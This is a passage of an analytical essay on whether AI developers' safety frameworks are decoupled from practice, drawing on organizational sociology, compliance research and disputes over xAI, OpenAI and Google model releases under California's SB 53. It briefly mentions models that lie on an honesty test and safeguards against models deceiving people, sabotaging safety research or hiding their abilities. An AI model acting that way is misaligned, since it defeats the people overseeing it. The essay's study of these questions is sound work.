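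The empty plans also seem to have helped companies avoid stronger reforms. Investors at the time wanted companies to stop letting one person serve as both chief executive and chair of the board. A company with an unused plan had less than half the odds of separating the two jobs as a company with no plan, and it was also less likely to add more outsiders to its board. Murray Edelman argued that symbols quiet the public, and the plans appear to have had a similar effect on professional investors with money at stake.

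A skeptic could answer that a chief executive strong enough to leave a pay plan unused could probably block board reform too. Westphal and Zajac controlled for the board's earlier power over the executive, as well as company size and profits, but no set of controls fully removes that doubt. The share price evidence is harder to dismiss. Investors may have read the announcement as a sign of generally good management, but even then they were paying more for shares because of a signal that half the companies did not back up.

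### Buybacks that stayed on paper

The same researchers measured this gap more precisely using share buybacks. In a buyback plan, a company announces how many of its own shares it will buy, usually without giving a date. Investors like buybacks because they return spare cash to shareholders. *Decoupling Policy from Practice* (Westphal and Zajac, 2001) studied 412 companies that adopted 544 buyback plans between September 1986 and December 1990. On average, a company bought 9% of the shares it could still have bought under its plan in a given year.

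Companies bought back less stock when the chief executive had more power over the board. Westphal and Zajac measured that power by how long the executive had served compared with the directors, how many directors had joined during the executive's tenure, whether the executive also chaired the board, and how much stock the directors owned. Companies also bought back less if they shared directors with other companies that had left buybacks or pay plans unfinished, or if they had an unused pay plan of their own. Most of these effects were larger when the chief executive was powerful. Westphal and Zajac concluded that boards learn from each other that a policy can go unused without harm, and that executives act on the lesson when it suits them.

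The effects were modest. In the main model, a typical increase in the chief executive's power was associated with buying back 0.4 percentage points less a year. A company whose linked firms had completed none of their buybacks bought back about two points less than one whose linked firms had completed them all. These differences are meaningful against an average of 9%, but they leave most of the variation unexplained. The study is more useful as evidence that powerful chief executives and the example of linked firms push companies toward decoupling than for predicting which companies will do it.

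The buyback study also adds to Meyer and Rowan's theory, in which decoupling protects the organization from clumsy outside demands. In the study, decoupling protects the people in charge, and an independent board with an interest in the policy can get it carried out. For AI, this suggests asking who inside a developer loses if the company follows its framework, and whether anyone with the power to insist on compliance wants to.

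### Decoupling and its lookalikes

A company can leave a policy unused without breaking any rule. For example, a company that announces a stock buyback and purchases nothing has usually stayed within the terms of its plan. It breaks the law only if it meant to mislead. Baker, Veit and Powell note in *Stock Repurchases And False Signals* that deliberately announcing a larger buyback than the company expects to carry out is illegal. Under SB 53, by contrast, failing to keep a promise in a framework is itself a violation. But many violations involve no decoupling, because the company doesn't pretend to follow its own rule, as when it openly releases a model the rule forbids.

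Delay can look like decoupling. The pay study could distinguish the two because companies either made grants immediately or never made them. The distinction is harder to draw in the buyback study, where 9% in one year could reflect either a facade or a buyer waiting for a lower price, although the researchers followed each plan for five years. For safety tests, the deadline is clearer. If a framework promises an evaluation before release, one that staff finish a week after release can't have informed the decision, however good it is.

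Honest disagreement about wording is the hardest explanation to rule out because, according to Meyer and Rowan, organizations protect themselves partly by keeping their goals vague. A company may sincerely believe an interpretation that also lets it launch on time. It helps to know whether the company wrote down that interpretation before it had a model to ship, and whether people with no stake in the launch interpret the wording the same way.

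### Ethics teams and the product launch

Before the current safety frameworks and the laws behind them, technology companies' main written commitments were ethical principles about fairness, privacy and accountability. Ali, Christin and colleagues (2023), in *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics*, studied the people who had to put those principles into practice. They held 25 interviews, 21 mainly with current or former ethics workers and four with machine-learning staff in other roles, and spent about 40 hours at talks, conferences and webinars.

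Colleagues rarely opposed the ethics workers and said they wanted to help, but their support weakened when a launch date arrived. A former engineer said that sometimes no vice president would back the ethics team if doing so would delay a product. Product teams often asked for a review only after they had trained the model, when a serious objection would have meant missing the deadline. One director, who did not work on ethics, said he had never needed to consult his company's fairness team because the company was well managed and such problems rarely surfaced. But academics had publicly criticized his part of the company several times for racial bias in its algorithms.

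Managers rewarded staff for improving metrics such as revenue and monthly users, and there was no accepted metric for fairness. An intern at a large company had to prove that the company would lose more money by leaving its platform unchanged than by slowing the platform down to prevent harm. He never saw evidence that strong. He also had three bosses in three months because the company kept reorganizing its teams, and each reorganization broke up working relationships that the ethics staff relied on. The ethics staff had little formal authority, so they had to raise objections at their own risk. One of them left his job because he expected to become a whistleblower with no protection.

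This is close to what Meyer and Rowan described, except that some ethics workers did change products, usually when they got involved early or persuaded engineers that a fairer product was a better one. Practice matched policy in only some teams, depending on who worked there.

The study is limited evidence about today's frontier developers. The researchers contacted more than 150 people, and many declined because of confidentiality agreements or legal advice. Those who agreed may have been unusually frustrated or unusually secure in their jobs. They mostly worked on fairness, and few could have pointed to a published threshold that a launch would breach. A framework with a clear threshold gives a safety team the kind of standard these workers wanted.

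For *Striving for Responsible AI*, Thuis and Levina (2025) spent three years studying one European telecommunications company that had appointed AI governance officers, set up an ethical council and built a software platform partly to keep its AI projects under control. They found that staff often used the platform differently from how its designers intended.

Horneber (2025), in *Understanding the Implementation of Responsible Artificial Intelligence in Organizations*, reviewed the research on responsible AI and concluded that policy–practice and means–ends decoupling can both help explain why it is weakly implemented. Horneber also found that AI practitioners can either promote reform or defend existing habits. The review shows that the pattern recurs, but it is weaker as a test of decoupling theory because it interprets earlier studies through that theory and does not compare it with a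 rival.

### Scoring the White House commitments

In July 2023 seven AI companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House, including to test models for dangerous abilities, protect model weights and report publicly on safety. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple followed in July 2024. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, tried to find out whether the companies had kept them.

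The researchers broke the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company has a program to detect insider threats. They then looked for evidence in material that each of the 16 companies had itself published by December 31, 2024. A company scored one point for each indicator that its documents showed it had met, and zero otherwise. The average score was 53%, with OpenAI highest at 83% and Apple lowest at 13%. Companies did worst on the security of model weights, where the average was 17% and 11 of the 16 scored zero.

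A zero in these figures means only that the researchers found too little public evidence, so the figures don't show the share of promises that companies kept. Most of the commitments did not require publication, and companies have good reasons not to disclose how they protect their model weights. Some of the companies scored on weight security hardly develop models. Apple had signed only five months before the cutoff, so its low score may be partly due to delay.

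High scores may overstate how well a company follows its policies. Companies earned points on the evidence of their own documents, and a decoupled organization is good at producing documents. A company whose staff ignore its well-written policy could outscore one that works carefully but doesn't write about it. The six companies that belonged to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI safety, took the top six places. This may be because they kept their commitments more faithfully or only because they publish more.

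The scores are therefore weak evidence of decoupling itself, but they do reveal the lack of monitoring that lets it thrive. Wang and colleagues point out that nobody created a mechanism to monitor the commitments or report progress to the public. A year and a half after the first companies signed, the researchers could not establish from everything the companies had published whether many of the promises had changed anything. They recommend more precise commitments and public reports on what each company did, and California has since made some of that reporting compulsory.

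### Three disputed releases

A release that seems to contradict a company's own framework is a more direct test. The Midas Project, a watchdog group that tracks AI companies' safety policies, has accused several developers of this. Gallagher sets out the group's case in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*. The group campaigns for stricter rules, so its account deserves the same scrutiny as the companies' defenses.

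In August 2025 xAI published a full version of its framework, six months after the deadline it had set itself. According to Gallagher, the framework barred xAI from deploying any model that lied more than 50% of the time on MASK, a test of honesty. One week later the company released Grok Code Fast 1, a coding model with a rate of 71.9%. xAI argued that the threshold did not apply to a model designed for coding. Gallagher replies that coding models often act on their own, which arguably increases the danger of losing control of them.

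If the rule was as Gallagher describes it, with no exception for coding models, this was a plain breach. It broke no AI law, because California did not enact SB 53 until the following month. The breach fits the theory of decoupling poorly. xAI had set a measurable limit, so anyone who knew the score could check it against that limit. Meyer and Rowan would have expected a company to avoid such a clear measure or to respect it, since exposure is supposed to damage an organization's legitimacy. xAI apparently judged that it could bear the damage. A precise public rule makes a breach easy to find, but someone still has to penalize it.

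xAI's later model Grok 4.1 Thinking scored 49%. Gallagher calls this an "honesty rate", but it makes sense as a comparison only if it is the rate of lying. The threshold may have led xAI to make the model more honest, which would count in favor of self-written rules. It may also have led xAI to train until the model just passed the test. The score fits both explanations.

OpenAI released its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex in early February 2026, a month after SB 53 took effect. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the model was the first to reach the "high" category for cybersecurity risk under the company's framework. Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* that the framework requires special safeguards for such models, to stop them from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding their abilities. The Midas Project alleged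 that OpenAI had released the model without these safeguards.

OpenAI did not claim to have put all those safeguards in place. It argued that the framework required them only when high cybersecurity risk occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods, and that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this ability. It called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and said it had used the model's safety report to clarify the intended meaning. Its internal Safety Advisory Group had agreed that the model fell short of long-range autonomy, but OpenAI also said it had no definitive way to measure that ability and relied on substitute tests.

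Nolan's reporting and Gallagher's account agree on these main facts. The dispute is over what the framework meant. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, read the documents and saw no ambiguity. Gallagher reports that two other outside commentators, Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler, concluded the same. Gallagher also points to a tension within the safety report. Its introduction says OpenAI is "activating associated safeguards", but a passage on page 29 acknowledges that the measures may not appear to meet the framework's standard.

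The timing is awkward for OpenAI because SB 53 provides a procedure for a company to amend an unclear rule before a launch, but OpenAI instead announced its reading of its own rule alongside the model that benefited from it. However, it put that reading in a public document where critics could find it, which suggests it was not trying to hide a gap between its policy and its practice. The case looks like a possible violation that depends on how a disputed sentence is interpreted. California's attorney general would not confirm or deny an investigation when Nolan asked in February 2026.

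OpenAI's duty does fit the theory in one respect, because it depended on the company's judgment that the model lacked autonomy, a quality that nobody can measure well. A company with a finished product has a strong incentive to reach that judgment. Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the framework of the rival developer Anthropic, described the same problem there. In a passage that Gallagher quotes, he wrote of "an enormous amount of pressure" under the old framework to conclude that Anthropic's models did not have the dangerous abilities in question. Karnofsky did not believe that Anthropic had made unreasonable calls, but a safety team can give in to such pressure without anyone writing anything false.

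On February 12, 2026, Google released an updated version of Gemini 3 Deep Think, a mode in which its Gemini model reasons at greater length. It scored 84.6% on a difficult reasoning test, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. According to Gallagher, Google promises in its framework to run new risk evaluations whenever an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". The Midas Project asked Google whether it had published any. A spokesperson replied that the existing evaluations applied because Deep Think ran on the older Gemini 3 Pro, and later added that further tests by Google had shown the update to be safe.

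The following week Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with a separate report. Gallagher infers that Deep Think had been running on this new model all along, and that for seven days people were using a frontier model while Google pointed to tests of its predecessor. That suspicion is reasonable but unconfirmed, because a mode that uses more computing on each problem can raise a score without a new underlying model.

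Google's first answer doesn't meet the rule as Gallagher quotes it, though, because the rule depends on how much performance improved, not on which model produced the improvement. A jump from 31% to 85% on one test is strong evidence of a material increase. The second answer would satisfy the rule if the evaluations were thorough and came before the launch. The quoted promise is to evaluate, so Google could keep it without publishing anything at the time. SB 53 separately requires a public report with a new or substantially modified model, so a late report might break the law even if Google had done all the testing.

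Of the three cases, this one is closest to what Meyer and Rowan described, because outsiders had to rely on Google's assurance that it had done the work behind the policy. It also has the weakest evidence of wrongdoing. If Google ran the tests, there was no decoupling, and at most it published a document late. Only Google's internal records, or someone who was there, could show whether it ran them.

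The Midas Project could challenge these three releases because the companies had left public evidence: a test score, a passage in a safety report, a sudden leap on a benchmark. A developer that quietly skipped a test would leave no such evidence. Public disputes therefore overrepresent open breaches and arguments about wording, and we can't use them to estimate how often developers secretly fail to implement their policies.

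## How compliance staff turn legal duties into tasks and documents

A legal duty can lose its purpose when someone turns it into tasks that employees can do and record. This can happen even if the company runs every test it promised, so that its practice matches its policy.

### One duty on its way through a company

Imagine how a well-meaning company might handle SB 53's duty to write and follow a plan for protecting unreleased model weights from theft.

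Lawyers read the statute and write a promise the company can keep, which is that it limits access to its model weights to staff with a business need. Compliance staff want something they can check, so they create a control, meaning a routine safeguard with a record attached. Every three months, each team leader must review the list of people who can copy the weights. One team leader opens the form, finds 140 names, recognizes about half and ticks "reviewed". Deleting a name might stop someone's experiment and bring a complaint that afternoon, while leaving it there causes the team leader no trouble. A vice president then signs a summary stating that team leaders completed every review on time. The company can produce two years of these signed summaries if the attorney general asks how it protects its weights.

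Nobody in this example lied, yet the number of people who could copy the weights may have risen every quarter. The lawyers' promise was loose, but it was still about access. The requirement lost its purpose when the compliance staff chose to count completed reviews. They could have set a cap of 30 people, or hired hackers once a year to try to steal the weights. Those controls also produce paperwork, but it would show whether the protection was bad. Because the form recorded only whether a review had happened, the team leader and the vice president had little reason to check anything else.

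Some translation is unavoidable because engineers can't act on a statute directly. It becomes managerialization when business aims shape the translation, as the wish to keep experiments running did here. The sociologist Lauren Edelman (not Murray Edelman) developed the idea in research on American civil rights law, including a 2001 article with Sally Riggs Fuller and Iona Mara-Drita. Critics of corporate diversity training, including these three, have argued that trainers define diversity so broadly that it includes parents and smokers, whom federal civil rights law does not protect. A duty not to discriminate can then become a course on getting along with all sorts of colleagues.

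### What courts and auditors can see

Outsiders often have only a company's own records to judge whether its controls work. In the 2003 law article *Cosmetic Compliance and the Failure of Negotiated Governance*, Kimberly Krawiec argued that American courts and regulators had made this problem worse. In fields from environmental law to employment discrimination, a company can reduce or escape liability by showing that it has an "effective" internal compliance system. Krawiec found little evidence that such systems reduce misconduct and growing evidence that they do not. Their outward features are easy to imitate, and a judge will struggle to tell a real system from an imitation, especially after something has gone wrong.

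The federal sentencing guidelines for organizations, one of her main examples, state that failing to prevent an offense does not by itself make a compliance program ineffective. This is fair, because no program prevents every offense, but it weakens the most obvious evidence that a program has failed and leaves judges to look at the program's features instead.

Krawiec expected two bad results. Companies that profit from breaking the law could protect themselves with imitation compliance programs, and companies that already behave well would have to buy much the same programs or risk harsh penalties when some employee eventually broke a rule. She objected that the law rewarded sincere and insincere companies alike, though she did not think most managers were insincere.

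Under SB 53, making a plan and carrying it out is itself the legal duty, not a defense against some other charge. But the difficulty of proof is similar, because a developer with a complete set of forms has good evidence that it followed its framework, regardless of what the forms measured.

The accounting scholar Michael Power made a related argument about auditors in *The Audit Society* (1997). As auditing spread from company accounts to hospitals, universities and much else, auditors increasingly checked an organization's system of controls rather than the quality of its work. They had a good practical reason, since an auditor can't repeat every operation or teach every class. But Power worried that organizations would reshape their work to make it easy to audit, and that people would take comfort from a clean audit while knowing nothing about the results. In the model weights example,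 an auditor who checked whether team leaders completed their reviews would find a perfect record.

### The argument over privacy departments

The departments that technology companies built to deal with privacy law are probably the closest precedent for the safety staff of an AI company. Scholars who have studied these departments disagree about whether they achieved much.

Bamberger and Mulligan give the more hopeful account in *Privacy on the Books and on the Ground*, based on interviews with chief privacy officers at American companies. The officers described doing more than the country's patchy privacy statutes required. Under pressure from the Federal Trade Commission, privacy advocates and the press, their companies began to consider what would surprise or upset customers, as well as whether the privacy notice was legally adequate. Officers with real authority could make customers'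 likely reactions part of product design.

Bamberger and Mulligan's later book, *Privacy on the Ground*, compared the United States with Germany, France, Spain and the United Kingdom. They told the privacy scholar Daniel Solove that they had also interviewed engineers in the same firms, as well as regulators. In the more rule-bound countries, such as France and Spain, companies tended to develop compliance processes instead of building privacy into their everyday practices.

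Ari Waldman, a law professor and sociologist, was much more pessimistic. Waldman (2018) built on the earlier work but argued that privacy also had to be a priority for the engineers who design products. *Privacy Law's False Promise* (Waldman, 2020) draws on interviews with engineers, privacy professionals and vendors to argue that weak training courses, audits and paper trails were standing in for real protection. He found that privacy professionals took a check-the-boxes approach, according to Axios' *The privacy smokescreen* (2019). In his account, companies also framed their duties narrowly as avoiding risk to themselves, which is a clear example of managerialization.

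According to a review in the online law journal Jotwell, Waldman's book *Industry Unbound* describes well-trained, well-meaning privacy professionals whose employers limit their influence and use their work to support data collection. Solove, who interviewed Waldman, wrote on his TeachPrivacy blog that many privacy programs are generally good, though he accepted that they have significant shortcomings.

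Both accounts could be right, because the researchers interviewed different people. Bamberger and Mulligan chose American privacy officers whom their peers had identified as industry leaders, so their findings show what a strong department can do rather than what is typical. Waldman interviewed more of the people who build products, who were better placed to notice when a policy never reached them. Neither set of interviews can show what the products would have looked like without a privacy department.

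They also have different implications for how to write a law. If Waldman is right, vague duties let companies decide what compliance means, whereas the European comparison suggests that detailed rules encourage companies to do only what the rules require. SB 53's framework duty is vague. The American privacy officers also worked under vague law, but a federal agency, advocates and reporters were ready to object to the results. Vagueness is much more dangerous when nobody outside the company can see the results.

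### Diversity programs that changed who became a manager

Interviews alone can't show whether a compliance office changes outcomes, but annual workforce data can help. Medium and large private workplaces in the United States report the race and sex of their staff to a federal agency every year. For *Best Practices or Best Guesses?*, Kalev, Dobbin and Kelly (2006) obtained these reports for 708 workplaces between 1971 and 2002. They also asked each workplace, usually through its human resources manager, when it had adopted any of seven diversity programs.

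The researchers then compared each workplace before and after it adopted a program. They controlled for changes that affected all workplaces in the same year, and for each workplace's size, its local labor market, lawsuits against it and other factors. The results below are changes in the odds that a manager belonged to each group. The odds are the group's share of managers divided by everyone else's share.

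| Program | White women | Black women | Black men |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diversity committee or task force | +19% | +27% | +12% |
| Full-time diversity staff | +11% | +13% | +14% |
| Affirmative action plan | +9% | No clear effect | +4% |
| Mentoring | No clear effect | +24% | No clear effect |
| Networking | +8% | No clear effect | −9% |
| Rating managers on diversity | +6% | No clear effect | −8% |
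| Diversity training | No clear effect | −7% | No clear effect |

The programs with the most consistent gains made a particular person or group responsible for progress. The other programs, which tried to change managers' attitudes or help workers make contacts, had mixed results. Yet by 2002, 39% of the workplaces had diversity training, while only 19% had a committee and 11% had full-time staff responsible for progress. Training and the other weaker programs did somewhat better in workplaces that had also made someone responsible.

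Even the best results were modest. A committee raised black women's share of management by almost 30%, but only from 1.4% of managers to 1.8%.

Outside pressure also mattered. Signing a federal contract, which requires employers to write an affirmative action plan, did not by itself make management more diverse. But after a federal compliance review, the odds of being in management rose by about 8% for both white women and black men. After a discrimination lawsuit, they rose by 15% for white women and by less for black women and black men.

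The study was observational, so a new chief executive, for example, could have led an employer both to appoint a committee and to promote more women. Kalev and colleagues tested for unusual changes in the two or three years before adoption, and repeated the analysis using only workplaces that adopted each program at some point. The results held up, which makes it less likely that employers with committees were simply improving anyway. *How Firms Turn Middle Managers into Diversity Leaders*, a later study by Kalev and Dobbin of more than 800 firms, again found that task forces worked well and that "paper" policies often backfired. Mentoring did much better than in the earlier study, so the ranking of individual programs is less certain than the value of making someone responsible.

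The economist Jonathan Leonard, whose research Kalev and colleagues discuss, studied the hiring goals in the affirmative action plans of 3,091 federal contractors. The goals were far too optimistic and almost no employer met them, but they still had positive effects. So a company that misses its own target did not necessarily write it for show.

Together, the diversity and privacy research suggests that departments worked when someone was accountable for a result and could influence decisions outside the department, and when someone outside the company could object. Waldman's privacy departments had sincere experts and plenty of documents, but little say over products. The evidence on authority comes mainly from the privacy interviews, because Kalev and colleagues recorded whether a committee existed but not how much power it had.

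### Engineers and the EU AI Act

*Engaged AI Governance* (Jarvers and Papakyriakopoulos, 2026) follows how AI law becomes tasks on a software team's to-do list at a startup that makes software to train and guide industrial workers. Simon Jarvers was also the company's AI governance officer, so he was studying his own work.

He went through the parts of the AI Act that seemed most relevant to developers and reduced them to 14 requirements, which the chief technology officer then reviewed. In November 2025, eight engineers, developers and product staff spent 90 minutes working out how to meet the requirements and placing each on a chart of effort against impact. The company turned the resulting plans into tickets in the software it used to assign ordinary work.

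Some requirements matched what the team already wanted, a pattern the researchers call convergence. The act calls for automatic logs, which the engineers also wanted for tracing errors that customers reported, so they installed one tool for both purposes. In other cases, existing practice was enough. The act requires companies to tell people when they are dealing with an AI system, and after a check confirmed that the product already did so, the team only had to document it.

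The researchers call the third pattern disconnection. Developers thought technical documentation had "negligible" value beyond compliance. They considered formal risk management a rigid process for auditors, since they already looked for risks informally when they tested and debugged code. Both landed in the chart's "Money Pit" corner. Developers took a requirement seriously when they saw that it helped users or themselves, but they tended to treat requirements that mainly served outside verification as box-ticking.

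The company's AI management system was already certified to ISO 42001, an international standard. Yet before the workshop, its AI governance existed mostly in Jarvers's head and in documents that his colleagues rarely used. This is close to what Power warned about, a certified system with little connection to the work.

The workshop changed some minds. One participant came to see governance "less like a necessary evil", though seven of the eight still agreed that it competed with product quality for time and resources. But all eight were talking to a colleague who wanted the project to succeed, and the study tracked what they did for only eight weeks. The company's products also fell outside the act's high-risk categories, so it was preparing voluntarily for rules that did not yet bind it. A company facing a fine might take documentation more seriously or might only produce more documents.

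### More staff and short statements

The pattern at the startup fits a much larger body of research. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviews 161 studies of people in industry who work on problems such as fairness, transparency and privacy in AI. In studies from 2019 to about 2022, this work often depended on individual volunteers. Later studies describe dedicated jobs, routine fairness tests and mandatory checklists, and at some companies good documentation counts toward an employee's performance targets.

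However, more than 120 of the 161 papers mention that companies give this work lower priority than other AI development. Staff in several studies feared that a lack of time and money would reduce their reviews to box-ticking. A few studies looked at fields such as finance, hiring and health care, where older privacy and discrimination laws apply. Companies there often responded to these laws by making fairness testing a formal requirement, but they rarely provided the systematic support or expert staff needed to do it properly.

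However, the review also found that the prospect of regulation alone often led companies to hire staff and fund internal reviews, and that employees cited the legal risk to persuade their managers. This suggests that even a weak law can strengthen the position of employees who want to do the work. But most of the studies relied on interviews and only two used controlled experiments, so they are much better evidence of how staff experience the work than of whether it makes AI systems safer.

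Public documents also show how companies and individuals respond to AI law. Mojica-Hanke, Aigbovbiosa-Igbinovia and Herbold (2026), in *Studying AI Act Mentions*, searched more than 4.2 million repository cards, the descriptive pages attached to models, datasets and demonstration apps on Hugging Face. As of September 2026, only 1,394 cards referred to the AI Act in a relevant way, and 1,128 of those did so mainly through short statements about compliance or responsibility. The 1,394 included 1,012 model cards, of which 955 mainly made such statements.

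A typical statement claims that the model complies or reminds European users that the act applies to them. Mojica-Hanke and colleagues observe that the statements focus on who is responsible for compliance and say little about how anyone achieves it. Some are also wrong. One owner argued that a model was not subject to the act's rules for general-purpose models because it fell below a computing threshold in the act, but that threshold appears only in nonbinding European Commission guidance.

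The study counted mentions of the act, which are not a measure of compliance. Many of these repositories have few duties under the act, and a developer can publish a required document without naming the law. The study also found a case where the act seems to have affected a real decision. The owners of Stable Diffusion 2.0 and 2.1, two older image generators, announced that they had retired the models, partly in anticipation of the act's requirements. Retiring an outdated model takes little effort, but it is a more substantial change than adding a sentence to a model card.

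### What carries over to frontier developers

Most of this evidence concerns ordinary AI companies and public repositories, not the handful of developers that frontier AI laws target. Deng and colleagues say it is unclear whether their findings apply to the development of large general-purpose models, and call for research inside companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind.

The Hugging Face findings apply least to companies with large legal departments and regular contact with the EU's AI Office, because such companies have little in common with a hobbyist who pastes a legal sentence into a model card.

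The startup study is more useful, but the startup's governance officer had to explain an outside law to engineers who had not asked for it. At frontier developers, safety frameworks came before the laws, and people worried about catastrophic risk helped write those frameworks, including Holden Karnofsky at Anthropic. Staff who designed a test for dangerous biological knowledge don't need to be persuaded that the test matters, so there is good reason to expect less managerialization of the tests themselves than in privacy or diversity programs.

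It is a weaker reason for optimism about the transparency duties. A safety researcher may care a lot about a test but very little about the quarterly summary of internal-use risks that the company sends to California. In the startup, developers gave the least weight to requirements that supported outside verification, and frontier AI laws consist largely of such requirements. A developer could therefore do serious safety work but give the public and the state little they can use to check it.

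The laws may also change who writes the frameworks. Now that companies can be fined for breaking a promise, their lawyers have good reason to review every line. The researchers' plan could become managerialized after the law adopts it, with the ambitious parts moved to internal documents that outsiders never see.

The people who write a framework may not have the power to enforce it, even if they are sincere experts like the privacy professionals Waldman studied. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group accepted that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked long-range autonomy, but this does not show whether the group could have stopped the launch if it had disagreed.

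The evidence from the diversity committees is the most encouraging, but also the hardest to apply. The committees were trying to change a number that their employers reported to the government every year, so a committee that achieved nothing could see that in the next report. A frontier developer's safety committee has no such number, so even with authority and good intentions it could drift far from its purpose before anyone noticed. It would help if developers reported numbers closer to that purpose, such as how many people can copy a model's weights or how often a test result has delayed a release.

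## How companies come to define what the law requires

SB 53 requires a developer to describe how it approaches catastrophic risk but doesn't set a standard for how good the approach has to be. An official or a judge will eventually have to decide whether a thin framework is enough. Lauren Edelman, the sociologist who developed the idea of managerialization, studied how American judges handled a similar problem in civil rights law. She found that they increasingly let the employers in the cases before them define what counted as compliance.

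### From a vague duty to a legal defense

The Civil Rights Act of 1964 banned discrimination at work in general terms and left employers to work out what counted as compliance. They responded by writing antidiscrimination policies, opening equal opportunity offices and setting up internal complaint procedures. Personnel managers, consultants and lawyers then recommended these structures to other employers. Managers fitted the procedures to business aims, so whoever handled a discrimination complaint might treat it as a personality clash.

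When an employee sued, the company's lawyers offered the procedures as evidence of good faith. Edelman divided the judges' reactions into three steps. In *reference*, a judge mentions a complaint procedure while describing the employer. In *relevance*, the judge treats the procedure as bearing on whether the employer discriminated. In *deference*, the judge infers from the procedure's existence that the employer complied, without asking whether it works. Deference gives other employers a legal reason to copy the procedure, and the cycle continues. Edelman called this legal endogeneity because the law's meaning comes partly from the organizations it regulates. Her fullest account is in her 2016 book *Working Law*.

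*The Sorry State of Civil Rights*, Dobbin's review of that book, explains why the process tends to favor employers. Judges define compliance only in response to the defenses that company lawyers bring them. A large company expects many lawsuits, so it can settle cases that might set a bad precedent for it and fight those that might set a good one. An employee usually has one case and little money. Edelman also found that employees' lawyers advised them to drop their suits when the employer produced a diversity program, so many weak programs never came before a judge.

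### Grievance procedures in court

In 1999 Edelman, Christopher Uggen and Howard Erlanger published a study of how the internal grievance procedure became a legal defense. They combined a survey of about 350 American employers with articles from personnel journals and federal court decisions. In the journals, personnel professionals advised employers that a grievance procedure would help them stay out of court or win there. Courts gave this advice little support at first, but employers followed it anyway. Judges then began to accept the procedures, largely because they had become common.

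The Supreme Court took a similar path. In 1986, in *Meritor Savings Bank v. Vinson*, it considered a bank's grievance procedure relevant to a sexual harassment claim but refused to treat the procedure's mere existence as a complete defense. It went further in two June 1998 rulings, *Faragher v. City of Boca Raton* and *Burlington Industries v. Ellerth*. Under those rulings, an employer can avoid liability for a supervisor's harassment if it took reasonable care to prevent and correct harassment and the employee unreasonably failed to use its procedures. The employer can't use this defense if the harassment led to a firing, a demotion or a similar official act.

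According to Dobbin, judges may now ignore evidence of widespread harassment and check only whether the employer has a grievance procedure. The 1998 rulings don't require judges to be so lenient. In one of them, the city of Boca Raton lost because it had never distributed its harassment policy to its beach staff. The problem arises when a lower court treats having a procedure as equivalent to taking reasonable care.

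In a 2011 study, Edelman, Linda Krieger and three colleagues examined how judges treated compliance structures in a random sample of 1,024 federal employment discrimination opinions from 1965 to 1999. They coded whether each judge mentioned these structures, treated them as relevant or deferred to them. Deference became more common over the period. It was most likely when the employee had little clout, and when the claim required the judge to rule on something about the employer that nobody could observe directly.

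Dobbin considers the evidence for Edelman's theory overwhelming. It is strong evidence that judges came to rely on these structures, but the opinions can't show how often the judges were wrong to do so. Some of the procedures may have worked, and an employer with a good one deserves some credit for it. Part of the increase may also reflect a changing mix of cases, because a written policy would hardly have helped an employer of the 1960s who openly refused to hire black workers. Dobbin accepts that symbolic measures sometimes promote opportunity, but he objects that employers keep them because of "evidence that they work in court" rather than evidence that they work.

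*Structure, Agency, and Working Law* (2019), a contribution to a symposium on Edelman's book, examines when symbolic structures might be effective and whether legal reform can limit endogeneity. Both issues matter for AI, where legislators have built whole statutes around a structure that companies invented.

### Company frameworks become law

Anthropic published the first safety framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, count 11 other companies that have since adopted similar frameworks. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised the British and South Korean governments that they would publish such frameworks. They also promised to set thresholds for intolerable risk, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds.

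California's first attempt at a frontier AI law, SB 1047, would have gone well beyond company practice. Governor Newsom vetoed it and then convened a group of experts to design a new approach, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025). eWeek's *Anthropic Backs SB 53* reports that Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both bills, described the new bill, SB 53, as a move away from liability and toward transparency. Williams and Freund write that the companies' frameworks served as a foundation for SB 53, the RAISE Act and the European rules.

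In Edelman's account, companies shape the law through the courts, years after a legislature has acted. Frontier AI companies instead shaped the statute before it passed, and they have yet to shape how courts interpret it.

| Stage | Frontier AI | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Companies create structures that signal compliance | Safety frameworks, safety officers and review committees, from 2023 | Observed, although some of these structures may work well |
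| Governments adopt the companies' form | Seoul commitments, then the state laws and the EU Code | Observed |
| The legal duty is vague | No fixed limit on risk in the state laws | Observed |
| Professionals spread a standard version | METR's public template | Partly observed |
| Managers recast the duty to suit business aims | Separate documents for legal compliance | Predicted; a separate document alone doesn't show it |
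| Courts mention, weigh and then defer to the structures | No known ruling | Predicted |

SB 53 also lets company practice shape what the law requires. One of the ten subjects a framework must cover is how the developer incorporates national standards, international standards and "industry-consensus best practices". If the leading developers all agreed on a weak test for biological risk, a company using that test could cite the last phrase in its defense.

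The spread of standard forms is at an early stage. Any company may copy the example framework that METR published for the EU Code and SB 53. METR warned that it did not believe the document was state of the art or reduced risks to acceptable levels, and that it would not recommend it if the rules did not exist, but a company could adopt the wording and leave out the warning. Something similar happened after the accounting scandals at Enron and other companies around 2000. According to Dobbin, Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, companies proposed ethics codes as a remedy, and regulators endorsed the idea. Companies then hired consultants, who wrote toothless, one-size-fits-all guidelines.

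METR, a nonprofit, was open about the limits of its template, whereas the diversity experts in Edelman's research exaggerated the legal risk to sell their programs. It would be a worse sign if law firms and auditors began treating the template's headings as a complete list of what a developer has to do.

### Anthropic's two documents

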